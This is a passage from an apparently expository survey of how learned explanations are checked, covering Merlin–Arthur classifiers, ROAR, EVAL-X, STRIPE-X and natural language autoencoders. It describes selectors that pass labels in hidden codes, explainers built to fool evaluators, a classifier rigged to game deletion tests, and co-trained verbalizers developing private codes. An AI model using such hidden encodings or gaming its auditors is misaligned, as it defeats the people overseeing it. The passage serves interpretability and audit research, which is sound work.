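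Yu and colleagues prove that a selection is optimal for their loss if it is sufficient to predict the label, leaves too little evidence outside it, and is short and unbroken enough. Zheng and colleagues show that a selection can meet all three conditions and still pass the label to the predictor in code. The selector can keep all the relevant evidence and add the first word of the text for one class or the first two for the other, so the predictor can ignore the evidence and count the opening words. Because the length penalty starts only above a set number of words, the extra words may add no penalty. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out bad selections that are also optimal. Zheng and colleagues add that the genuine evidence makes the code harder to notice.

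### An opponent that forges the signal

Counting opening words fails as a code if someone else can send the same signal. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents a design based on this idea. The names come from a kind of interactive proof in which a verifier with limited computing power checks the claims of a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. The predictor, Arthur, may answer "don't know". One selector, Merlin, is trained to make Arthur's answers right, while a second, Morgana, is trained to make them wrong. Arthur isn't told which selector sent the selection it receives.

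Their example uses pictures of boats and islands, with sea and sky equally common in both classes. Merlin could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, and an ordinary predictor would learn the code. But boat pictures also contain sky, and if Morgana sends a patch of it, Arthur answers "island" and incurs a loss. Training therefore pushes Arthur towards answering "don't know" to both sea and sky, and Merlin towards sending parts of the boat or the island. The same pressure works against Zheng and colleagues' opening words, since Morgana can keep one word of a negative review as easily as Merlin can keep one from a positive review.

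Wäldchen and colleagues turn this into a guarantee about *precision*. To compute the precision of one selection, take all the inputs that contain the selected features and find the share that belong to the same class. The selector's precision is the average over all inputs. Two error rates that anyone can measure on test data place a lower limit on it:

- ε_c is how often Arthur fails to give the right class from Merlin's selection.
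- ε_s is how often Arthur gives the wrong class from Morgana's selection. "Don't know" doesn't count as wrong here.

Both rates refer to whichever class has more errors. The theorem, for data with two classes and no randomness in the labels, is

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ ε_s / α) / (1 − ε_c + κ ε_s / (αB)).

B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. The other two, κ and α, are assumptions about the data and about Morgana. When ε_c is 0.05, ε_s is 0.02 and the classes are equal in size, κ and α change the guarantee as follows.

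| κ | α | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

The number κ measures asymmetric feature correlation in the data. In an example where κ is 6, one class has six pictures that each show a different fish and one picture of six fruits. The other class has six pictures that each show a different fruit and one picture of six fish. Each fish appears once in each class, so seeing it gives no information about the class. Even so, Merlin can send fish for the first class and fruit for the second, and Arthur will be right on 12 of the 14 pictures. Morgana can exploit this code only on the two pictures that show six objects.

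Nobody can yet confirm that κ is small for a real dataset. κ can't exceed the number of features in an input, but that number is enormous if any set of pixels counts as a feature. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that Merlin would find it hard to discover patterns that make κ large, even where they exist. They also show that Yu and colleagues' opponent misses the fish and fruit code on most pictures, so a guarantee for that design would need a similar assumption.

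The number α is Morgana's success rate on inputs of the wrong class that contain a feature Merlin could use, divided by Merlin's success rate in the right class. A weak Morgana makes α small and also makes ε_s look small, so an auditor who assumed that α was 1 might overestimate the system's precision.

This matters for a use that Wäldchen and colleagues suggest, in which an auditor tests a company's hiring system with the auditor's own Morgana. The auditor doesn't need to understand Arthur or Merlin, but does need a Morgana as powerful as the company's Merlin. For small tables of data, the auditor can avoid training a Morgana by trying every selection of features. With 14 features and seven shown at a time, there are only 3,432 selections per person. A second theorem covers this case and shows that if errors remain on a share ε of the data when Arthur faces a perfect Morgana, precision is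 exactly 1 on some subset containing at least 1 − ε of the data.

In the most telling experiment, the researchers trained a system on census data to accept only men. Merlin could show one feature per person and was penalised for showing "sex". When Morgana had no influence on training, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, and the system discriminated successfully while hiding the reason. When training also required Arthur to resist Morgana, Merlin went back to showing "sex". A larger penalty made Merlin hide it again, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the discrimination stopped.

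The researchers had removed the marital status and relationship features from the data for this test because both correlate strongly with sex. When they left these features in, Merlin could use them to communicate sex. A user would see a feature that predicts the decision and would have to recognise it as a stand-in for sex.

On pairs of handwritten digits, the guaranteed precision was always below the measured precision, as a lower bound should be. The two were close for large selections, but the guaranteed precision dropped sharply for very small ones. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the short explanations that are easiest to read.

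### Selectors and rules that people can read

Merlin–Arthur training gives the user the strongest guarantee of any of these designs, because the selected features must predict the class no matter who selects them. "Gripping" wouldn't qualify if it also occurred in many negative reviews. But the guarantee is about the link between the features and the label, and doesn't explain why Merlin chose one informative feature over another or what else in the input affected the choice. REAL-X, Hide&Seek and the complement predictor don't explain this either.

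Zheng and colleagues consider that question central. They think a selector should collect all the relevant evidence without taking sides and leave the decision to the predictor, and that nobody can confirm it does so without understanding how it works. A user who only wants to know whether the displayed evidence supports the answer does not need that understanding, because a proof about the message can settle the matter. Someone who wants to know why the system gave the answer can reasonably ask for it, since part of the reason may lie in the selector.

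One way to meet the demand is to make the explainer a formula people can read. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) do this in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* for networks that classify graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. The usual self-explaining design selects part of the graph and predicts from that part alone. They prove that, for a perfectly accurate model that makes all-or-nothing selections, two common kinds of training loss are lowest when the selector picks the smallest part that still produces the same answer, which they call a trivial explanation.

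Trivial explanations work well when the answer depends on whether a particular pattern is present, but they can mislead otherwise. For example, the rules "the graph has at least one connection" and "every point has at least one connection" both give the answer "yes" for a triangle. A single connection is a trivial explanation for both, so the user can't tell the rules apart. Under the first rule, deleting that connection wouldn't change the answer, because two others remain. The pressure to be brief is enough to make the explanation uninformative, even without a hidden code.

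Their remedy is to train a second channel alongside the selector. It adds up the features of all the points in the graph, multiplies the totals by a few weights and squashes the result to between 0 and 1. A small network then combines the two channels and learns which to use. In one artificial task, the points are red or blue and the model must tell which colour is more common. The trained model relied on the second channel, whose weights gave the correct rule of comparing the two counts. Accuracy stayed at 99% or more with the selector's channel switched off, but fell to 50% with the second channel switched off.

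In another task, the graph had to contain a ring and at least two red points. The model used both channels, and Azzolin and colleagues could read from the weights that the second one responded to two or more red points. The audit of this half of the answer can stop at reading the weights, even though the channel was trained jointly with the rest of the model. The formula they give is the channel's actual computation, so there is no further selector whose basis for choosing could differ from it.

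People can read a rule only where the model relies on a simple one, and that depends on training. On a dataset of chemical compounds screened against HIV, most of the trained models used the rule, and it slightly improved their scores. On a dataset of compounds that may cause mutations, every model relied on the selector's channel alone. A chemist who asked why one of those compounds was classified as dangerous would see a part of the molecule highlighted by a neural network, and would need to audit that network like any other selector.

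## Scoring selected features with a second trained model

Most of the designs above keep a learned selector, so someone still has to check its selections. The obvious way is to delete the selected words, run the predictor on the rest, and see whether its confidence drops.

This check has two weaknesses. First, a predictor may fail on partial inputs only because it has never seen any. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. A standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on similarly blanked photographs reached 63.5%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information.

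The second weakness is that a developer can rig the result. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) put a film-review classifier inside a program that detects whether a test has deleted words from the review. The program returns the classifier's usual answer for whole reviews, but reports almost no confidence in that answer when words are missing, which makes the deleted words look essential. The average drop in confidence for one explanation method rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and explanations for whole reviews hadn't changed. Randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with this program, higher than the 0.38 that LIME scored without it.

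Both weaknesses are reasons to score explanations with an *evaluator model*, a second trained model. Doing so makes the regress literal, because one learned function scores the output of another.

### Retraining on what the selector keeps or removes

Hooker and colleagues' method is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by the importance the explainer gives them.
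2. Replace the top share, say 10%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images, and repeat this five times to even out chance differences.
4. Measure accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the explanation scores.

The first test used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and a ranking that put the useless features first. When features were removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until the useless features were all removed. On real photographs, three popular ways of ranking pixels did no better than a random ranking.

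Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) introduced FRESH in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. It uses one model to score the words of a text, keeps the highest-scoring words, and trains a new classifier on those words alone. They proposed it as a way to build an explainable model, and they call the selected words faithful by construction because the classifier receives nothing else. Other researchers use the procedure to score explanations, taking high accuracy to mean that the selected words are sufficient.

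Either way, the new classifier trains on the selector's output, just as a jointly trained predictor does. If the selector keeps one word of each positive review and two of each negative one, the classifier can learn to predict the label from the number of words. Jethani and colleagues object to retraining for this reason. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) makes the same objection to ROAR, since a retrained classifier can infer the class from the location of the missing pixels.

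The code doesn't always help the explainer. In one example, an L2X model encoded each digit in the location of one pixel. A classifier trained on those single pixels could learn the code and do about as well as L2X's own predictor. But if an auditor removes the pixel and keeps the rest of the image, the digit is still legible and accuracy stays high, so ROAR correctly gives the explanation a bad score.

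ROAR is worse at detecting omissions. In Puli and colleagues' three-feature example, x₃ determines whether the label follows x₁ or x₂, and the selector shows whichever one applies but never x₃. When it shows x₁, removing x₁ leaves x₂, which is irrelevant in this case, and x₃, which is useless without x₁. The retrained classifier then performs at chance, so ROAR gives its best possible score to an explanation that omits x₃.

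Puli and colleagues prove the same result for FRESH, but they describe FRESH as predicting from the features the selector left out, while Jain and colleagues' classifier trains on the selected ones. The conclusion still holds for Jain and colleagues' version, because the label matches the selected value 90% of the time and a classifier with all three features could do no better.

ROAD, a variant of ROAR, is designed to hide the locations of the missing pixels. It fills each gap with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, much as Hide&Seek fills gaps with random values. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) accepts that this filling keeps the classifier from using the mask.

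Both ROAR and ROAD scores can also improve when a map of pixel importance is blurred, even though blurring can't add information about the model, because the blurring program has no access to it. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop), Song, Cha and Seo found that blurring improved the ROAR score in at least 74 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in at least 76.

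They trace this to the shape of the masks. On bird photographs, a retrained classifier was right 71% of the time after they removed half the pixels at random, but only 28% of the time after they removed a random rectangle of the same area. Neither mask depended on the classifier, but the rectangle scored much better (lower accuracy counts as better here) because it destroyed more of the bird.

Song and colleagues also give a small example in which an accurate explainer gets a worse ROAR score than a useless one. The label always equals x₁, but a badly trained model might rely on x₂. The accurate explainer names whichever feature the model relies on, while the useless one always names x₁ and scores better because removing x₁ always destroys the information about the label. ROAR rewards finding the features that matter in the data, which may not be the ones the model uses. Retraining on the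 model's own answers instead of the true labels would fix this example, but not the preference for solid blocks.

### An evaluator that trains on random masks

Jethani and colleagues' EVAL-X finishes training its evaluator without using a single selection from the explainer. Training maximises the average of

log q(y | x ⊙ r), where each rⱼ is 1 or 0 with probability ½,

and q is the probability that the evaluator gives to the correct label y. REAL-X trains its predictor in the same way. The auditor then freezes the evaluator, runs it on the explainer's selections and compares its accuracy with that of the model under audit. A sharp drop suggests encoding.

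Because the masks are random, they carry no information about the label. The evaluator therefore can't learn the selector's code and has to rely on the words themselves. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best possible evaluator outputs

P(y | x_v = a),

the probability of the label given only that the features in mask v have the values a. The definition of encoding compares this probability with the one that also takes the selector's choice into account.

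The one-pixel explanations failed this test badly, and so did the joint models' explanations of chest X-rays. L2X classified 75.0% of the X-rays correctly, but the evaluator classified only 54.0% correctly from the regions L2X had selected. For BASE-X the figures were 74.3% and 51.7%. About half of the X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so the evaluator did little better than guessing.

On the artificial data, EVAL-X was much less sensitive. In one dataset, BASE-X usually left out the deciding feature and REAL-X never did, yet EVAL-X's accuracy was 68.5% on BASE-X's selections and 68.6% on REAL-X's, too small a difference to reveal the omission.

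### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues define two standards for such scores. A score *weakly detects* encoding if the explanations with the best possible score do not encode. It *strongly detects* encoding if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one.

ROAR and FRESH fail the weak standard, as the three-feature example shows. EVAL-X passes it, provided that the auditor averages the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label and doesn't just count right answers. The proof goes roughly as follows:

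1. The average is highest when, for every input, the shown values give the same probabilities for the label as the full input does.
2. In that case, nothing else about the input can improve the prediction.
3. The selector's choice of mask depends on the input, so it can't improve the prediction either. The explanation therefore doesn't encode.

An explanation that shows every feature always reaches this maximum, but it doesn't help a reader who wants a short one. When length is limited, the highest-scoring explanation may be one that encodes. In the three-feature example, showing x₃ together with whichever of x₁ and x₂ applies scores −0.33, the maximum. If the selector may show only one feature, the encoding selector scores −0.44, while always showing x₁ scores −0.61 and always showing x₃ scores −0.69. EVAL-X therefore fails the strong standard, because it scores the encoding explanation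 above two that don't encode.

Accuracy is an even worse measure. When the encoding selector shows that x₁ is 1, the evaluator gives the label 1 a probability of 0.7, so it predicts 1. That prediction is right 90% of the time, as often as a prediction from the complete selection. A logarithmic score falls when the evaluator is less confident than it could have been, but accuracy doesn't. In their experiments, Puli and colleagues found that accuracy and AUC, the two measures Jethani and colleagues had used, could both give encoding explanations the top score.

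The failure under a length limit affects REAL-X too, because its selector trains against the same kind of evaluator. Puli and colleagues ran REAL-X with a limit of one feature on artificial data where one feature decides which of two others matters. On at least 80% of inputs, REAL-X made the same selection as an explainer they had designed to hide the deciding feature.

### A penalty for encoding

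STRIPE-X, which Puli and colleagues designed to meet the strong standard, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · φ, where φ is the average of I(E_v; y | x_v = a).

E_v is 1 if the selector chose mask v and 0 otherwise. φ measures how much knowing the selector's choice reduces the remaining uncertainty about the label for a reader who already knows the shown values. φ is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. In the three-feature example, φ is about 0.10 for the encoding selector, so with α at 20 its score drops from −0.44 to −2.48. The other scores stay the same.

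An explanation that doesn't encode can't score below −H(y), the score for always predicting the labels' overall frequencies. With two equally common labels, −H(y) is −0.69. An encoding explanation has a positive φ, so a large enough α lowers its score below −H(y).

A fainter code has a smaller φ, so α must be larger to guarantee detection. No single value of α is therefore sure to catch every code, and STRIPE-X meets the strong standard only in a qualified sense. Puli and colleagues used α = 20 throughout. With that value and two equally common labels, their proof guarantees detection only when φ is above about 0.035.

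The images used to test the scores had four patches, two of a plain colour and two showing a cat or a dog. The colour determined which of the two animal patches set the label. A higher score is better in every column.

| Patches shown | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal that sets the label | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
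| The animal that sets the label, without the colour | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch that best supports the answer | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| One colour patch for "dog", the other for "cat" | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

Only STRIPE-X scores all three encoding explanations below the two non-encoding explanations. ROAR detects the crude code in the last row but gives the two subtler ones the maximum score. When REAL-X was limited to a single patch, it made the selections in the third row for every image.

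The penalty weakens the case against the regress argument, because estimating φ requires another trained model. This model predicts from the shown values whether the selector would have chosen that mask, once with the label and once without it. If the label improves the prediction, the choice and the label share information. The estimate is imperfect, since the explanation in the first row doesn't encode and should have a penalty of zero, but the penalty lowered its score by 0.04.

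Puli and colleagues then applied STRIPE-X to the explanations that Llama 3 wrote for short film reviews. On about 1,000 test reviews, the explanations scored −0.50 on EVAL-X, well above the floor. The estimate of φ was 0.114, which brought the STRIPE-X score down to −2.78.

The score was low because Llama 3 usually listed the adjective that applied to the movie but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied. Both trained models behind the score could have been wrong, but anyone can confirm the omission by comparing Llama 3's explanations of the same review with and without the instruction to swap the adjectives.

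### Encoded explanations that pass

Hsia and colleagues tried to fool EVAL-X. They used long film reviews and a classifier with 92.5% accuracy, and counted an explanation as caught if the evaluator's accuracy was more than ten points lower.

The first scheme takes the classifier's answer and picks the words in the review that are most typical of that answer, based on how often each word occurs in positive and negative training reviews. It uses nothing else about the classifier, so it would pick the same words for any classifier that gave the same answer. The evaluator was right 61.5% of the time with one word per review and 77.6% with five, so the scheme failed the test in both cases. It passed with ten words, at 83.7%, and with a hundred, at 92.4%. The ten-word result is an average over five evaluators and varied by about five points, so the scheme would probably have failed with some of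 them.

This is consistent with Puli and colleagues' proof, because Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy and AUC rather than log probability, and the proof excludes short selections. The evaluator also made no mistake, since words such as "wonderful" do predict a positive review. But they don't show how the classifier weighed them against the rest of the text, which Zheng and colleagues' three-word selector also conceals.

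The second scheme is more damaging because it exploits the evaluator's errors. If the explainer has a copy of the evaluator, it can try the words of a review one at a time until one makes the evaluator give the classifier's answer. A single word is enough to match the classifier's accuracy, even though that word may mean nothing. For the case where the explainer has no copy, Hsia and colleagues trained four stand-in evaluators on the same reviews and let them vote on the words. Selections of 50 words or more then passed, with accuracies of 83.0% at 50 words and 91.0% at 100.

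Puli and colleagues give an extreme example of this failure. Two features are pure noise, but a faulty evaluator predicts 1 whenever it receives the first and 0 whenever it receives the second. A selector that correctly predicts the label and passes the evaluator the matching noise feature gets a perfect score.

### What an auditor still has to trust

The evaluator is a learned function, as premise 6 implies, but it is easier to audit than the explainer. It predicts labels from partial inputs, so any labelled test set can be used to measure how well it does this.

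Jethani and colleagues' artificial data has 11 features, which allow only 2,048 masks, so they could train a separate model for every mask and compare the results with those of the single evaluator. The evaluator's AUC was slightly too low, by at most 0.027 for REAL-X, L2X and INVASE on the first two datasets. On one dataset, L2X scored marginally higher than INVASE with the evaluator but lower with the separate models. An auditor can therefore rely on the evaluator to detect large differences between methods, but not to rank methods with close scores.

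Nobody can train a separate model for every mask of a digit image, and random masks essentially never leave just one pixel visible. The 11.4% accuracy on L2X's selections might therefore reflect the evaluator's own weakness. About 11.4% of the standard test images are ones, so an evaluator that always answered "one" would get the same score.

Here an auditor can check any single pixel without training an evaluator, by counting how often each digit occurs when the pixel is dark and when it is light. The resulting table gives the best possible prediction from that pixel, and would show directly whether L2X's pixels are as uninformative as they look. With 20 pixels, the table would have far too many cells to fill, so the auditor would have to rely on the evaluator again.

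*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes giving the explainer only training data. The auditor rebuilds a predictor from the explanations and scores them by that predictor's accuracy on new cases. Because the explainer never receives those cases, it can't encode their answers. However, the score measures how well explanations work across many cases, so a doctor can't use it to check whether the explanation for one patient is honest.

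The auditor also has to trust that nobody has fitted the explainer to the evaluator. Hsia and colleagues' four stand-ins show that keeping the evaluator secret isn't enough if others can train a similar one on the same data. A developer who tries dozens of explainers and keeps the one with the best EVAL-X score is also selecting for explainers that benefit from the evaluator's errors, perhaps without meaning to. An evaluator trained together with the explainer is never independent of it.

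## Text explanations of activations and the checker trained with them

One recent method, the natural language autoencoder, deliberately trains an explainer and its evaluator together. The explainer describes a language model's internal state in ordinary text, and the evaluator, a second network, tests each description by trying to recover that state from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic presented the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026). Anthropic had already used it to audit one of its Claude models before release.

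### How a natural language autoencoder works

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers called an *activation*. These numbers contain information about the text so far and about what the model may write next, but people can't understand that information just by looking at the numbers.

The autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the language model under study, the target model. The *verbalizer* receives one activation, h, in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a description z. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and outputs an estimate of the activation, rec(z). Training lowers the average of

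‖h − rec(z)‖²,

the squared distance between the real activation and the estimate. Researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

A reconstructor that always output the mean activation would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If the activations' average squared distance from their mean is 0.5 and the reconstructor's average squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

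Training has two stages:

1. *Warm start.* Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that break off at a random point and writes down what a language model might be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.
2. *Reinforcement learning.* The verbalizer writes descriptions of new activations, and the reconstructor turns them back into activations. Training makes the descriptions with small errors more probable, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its warm start. On the same batch, the reconstructor adjusts its parameters to reduce its error on those descriptions. The FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

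The target model stays frozen, so the explainer cannot influence its answers. Only the explainer (the verbalizer) and its checker (the reconstructor) train jointly. They adapt to each other as a selector and a predictor do, except that the verbalizer passes text instead of a mask. L2X is the closest of the earlier designs, since its selector trains with a stand-in while the original model stays fixed. Within one training step, the reconstructor is held fixed when it scores the verbalizer's text. But the reconstructor is also trained on the verbalizer's wording, and the updated reconstructor provides the next step's reward.

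### What a good reconstruction shows

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in the objective requires the description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the FVE rose. They think enough further training would probably produce hidden codes even with the warm start, although they have not seen this happen.

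To look for such codes, they rewrote the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Shuffling the paragraphs, paraphrasing them or translating them into French caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. This is good evidence against codes that depend on word order, punctuation or exact phrasing, but weaker evidence against a code in the content. Suppose the verbalizer writes "mirror" whenever a story contains a compass, and the reconstructor has learned that "mirror" means a compass. A paraphrase would still mention a mirror and a French translation would contain "miroir", so the reconstruction could still succeed.

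A description can therefore identify an activation without describing it correctly, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies a book without saying what it is about. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, could use its descriptions to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet linear *probes*, which are weighted sums fitted to read one property from activations, were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev took the 95.7% mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good.

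The reconstructor might still help sort true claims from false ones, because deleting a false claim should do little harm to the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by using a smaller Claude model to split descriptions into single claims and compare each with the text the target model had read. They then deleted one claim at a time. On average, deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was unreliable for individual passages. They call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier".

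Claims about the theme of a passage were true more often than claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description got the subject right but mentioned a source that the passage did not name. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read descriptions for repeated themes and treat individual details with suspicion.

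Used this way, the method has helped with real investigations. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. The descriptions only helped them find the evidence, which was in the training data and can be checked without trusting the verbalizer.

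### Unsupported claims

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how often the descriptions are wrong, using the autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models. A language model judge read only the description and answered questions about the original passage, such as its topic or tense, and was right 79.4% to 85.7% of the time. Another judge compared each claim in the description with the passage. Between 76.3% and 92.6% of the claims were unsupported by the passage or contradicted it.

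A description can be useful even when it is mostly wrong, because a wrong detail is often of the right kind. One passage gave the real name of the singer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description contained three different real names, all wrong. A reader would still learn that the passage was about a person's real name, which is enough to answer many questions about the passage.

The problem grew during training. Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders for three open models and tested them at regular intervals. They combined the share of unsupported or contradicted claims and the number of writing defects, such as unfinished sentences, into one index. Its correlation with the FVE was 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 in the three models. The correlation does not prove that better reconstruction causes false claims, since both could rise during training for some other reason, and Lek and colleagues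 leave open whether the two must rise together. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude models, so neither group saw false claims disappear as the score improved.

These figures measure errors about the input text, but a claim that is absent from the text may still be right about the computation. In one Anthropic example, Claude Opus 4.6 has read the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ends in "grab it". The description mentions "rabbit", a word the model has not yet written. Editing the description and feeding the change back into the model could alter the rhyme, so the model was probably preparing that word. To allow for such cases, Lek and colleagues do not score predictions about later text or claims about hidden computation.

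The same difficulty can affect claims that they do score. A passage about a Korean dynasty might lead the model to represent a king whom the passage never names. A description saying that the text mentions him would be false about the text but informative about the activation. Conversely, a claim that matches the text may concern something that did not affect the model's answer. The 76% to 93% is therefore not an error rate for statements about the model's reasoning, but it is a reason to distrust them, because they come from the same verbalizer and nobody can check them against a passage.

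The judge is another learned function, as expected from premise 6. It has to quote the passage whenever it labels a claim supported or contradicted, so a person can check those verdicts against the quote. "Unsupported" verdicts are harder to confirm because they rest on the absence of evidence, but a person can still read the whole passage, which is at most about 1,000 tokens long.

### What Flow-NLA changes

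Lek and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was training the reconstructor to produce a single best guess. A description often fits many activations, and the best guess depends only on their average, so information that rules out some of those activations without changing the average earns no reward.

Their example has four equally likely activations, each a direction on a flat surface: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). Suppose the true activation points right and its description is "horizontal". This rules out half the possibilities, but right and left average to zero, just as all four directions do. If the reconstructor guesses "right", its squared error is 0 when the activation is right and 4 when it is left, for an average of 2. Without the description, the four errors would be 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the description does not improve the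 score even though it is true and informative.

Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor tries to remove the noise. Suppose the noisy copy is at (0.55, 0.5), roughly midway between right and up. At the noise level Lek and colleagues use for the example, the probability of "right" is about 51% without the description. The description "horizontal" rules out up and raises that probability to more than 95%. Flow-NLA rewards the description for helping the reconstructor remove the noise more accurately, adding up this benefit over many noise levels, from almost pure noise to almost none.

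The table compares autoencoders trained with the ordinary score and with Flow-NLA. All figures are percentages.

| Target model | Questions answered, ordinary | Questions answered, Flow-NLA | Unsupported or contradicted claims, ordinary | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7 | 80.3 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2 | 83.8 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 77.5 | 78.4 | 81.3 | 72.8 |

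The descriptions remained about as useful and contained fewer unsupported claims, though most claims were still unsupported. Some of the improvement may come from other changes. For example, Flow-NLA scores descriptions with a running average of recent reconstructors, which makes the reward steadier. The new reward doesn't check whether a claim is true, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still favour unsupported wording. The reconstructor still trains on the verbalizer's output, so the two can adapt to each other.

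### Flipping one claim at a time

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested which claims in a description the reconstruction depends on. The reconstruction scores 0 when it is no closer to its own activation than to an unrelated one, and 1 when it is perfect. The test replaces one claim with a false alternative, leaves the rest of the description unchanged, and runs the reconstructor again. If the score drops by more than a set threshold, the claim is *grounded*.

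Dingeto applied this to 1,517 specific claims from the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The descriptions had a high average score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. Nearly all the specific claims could have been replaced without much effect on the score.

The true share of grounded claims is probably higher, because the audit is not very sensitive. In a control test where the activation was known to contain a topic, a related method recovered it only 28% of the time. If the audit also found only 28% of the grounded claims, the true share would be about 7.5%. This correction is rough because the control used topics rather than details, but it suggests that a more sensitive audit would still find most claims ungrounded.

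The audit also depends on a language model to write the replacements. The first model Dingeto tried changed exactly one claim in only 68.4% of cases. It often also rewrote the surrounding text, which damaged the reconstruction further and made about seven times as many claims look grounded. A second model made valid replacements 99.3% of the time, and the reported results use it. This is the regress problem on a small scale, and Dingeto dealt with it by checking the edits, which is much easier than checking the explainer.

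The high score seems to come from the gist of the descriptions:

| Change to the description | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Grammatical words hidden | 0.72 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words hidden | 0.04 |

Probes also had trouble finding specific facts in the activations. After a correction for guessing, they recovered facts about 6% of the time and the gist about 18% of the time. So most of the details were missing from the activations, at least in a form that a linear probe could read, and the verbalizer invented details in their place rather than simply failing to report what was there.

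Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims, which is an obvious remedy. In both, the reward rose during training, but the separate audit showed no increase in grounded claims. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

### Private codes

For real text, there is no complete list of what an activation contains, so Dingeto also used artificial stories, which a program wrote from a template with five slots: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Small language models learned to predict these stories, and new autoencoders learned to describe the models' activations at a point after the object but before the activity. The activation could therefore contain the first three facts but not the last two, which the model had not yet read.

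In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, then juggles and finds a bead. In the story the verbalizer produced, Mia is at a market with a mirror, then paints and finds a shell. The verbalizer's story had a reconstruction score of 0.94. The table shows how far the score fell when Dingeto replaced each word.

| Word in the description | Word in the story | Drop in the score | Grounded at 0.05? |
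|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 | No |
| market | forest | 0.10 | Yes |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 | Yes |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 | Yes |
| shell | bead | 0.00 | No |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly at all on the only true one. The clearest case is "paint". The model has not reached that activity yet, so the activation cannot contain it, and the word must be conveying something else to the reconstructor. Dingeto calls wording a *private code* if it is false as read but a co-trained partner relies on it. Like the count of selected words in Zheng and colleagues' selector, it is a signal that the partner can use but the reader would misunderstand.

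All five standard training runs developed private codes, three with these stories and two with a marketplace version with different slots and templates. Nobody had designed the codes or rewarded them separately. The share of claims that were grounded and the share that were true differed by 0.30 to 0.80.

Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never trained on the audited verbalizer's output. In the slots with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from between 0.53 and 0.89 to between 0.08 and 0.23. True grounded claims survived the change, though a reconstructor that was simply worse should have reduced them too. The result was similar when the independent reconstructor had learned from descriptions with different sentence patterns and a different slot order. The codes were evidently specific to the verbalizer and reconstructor that had trained together.

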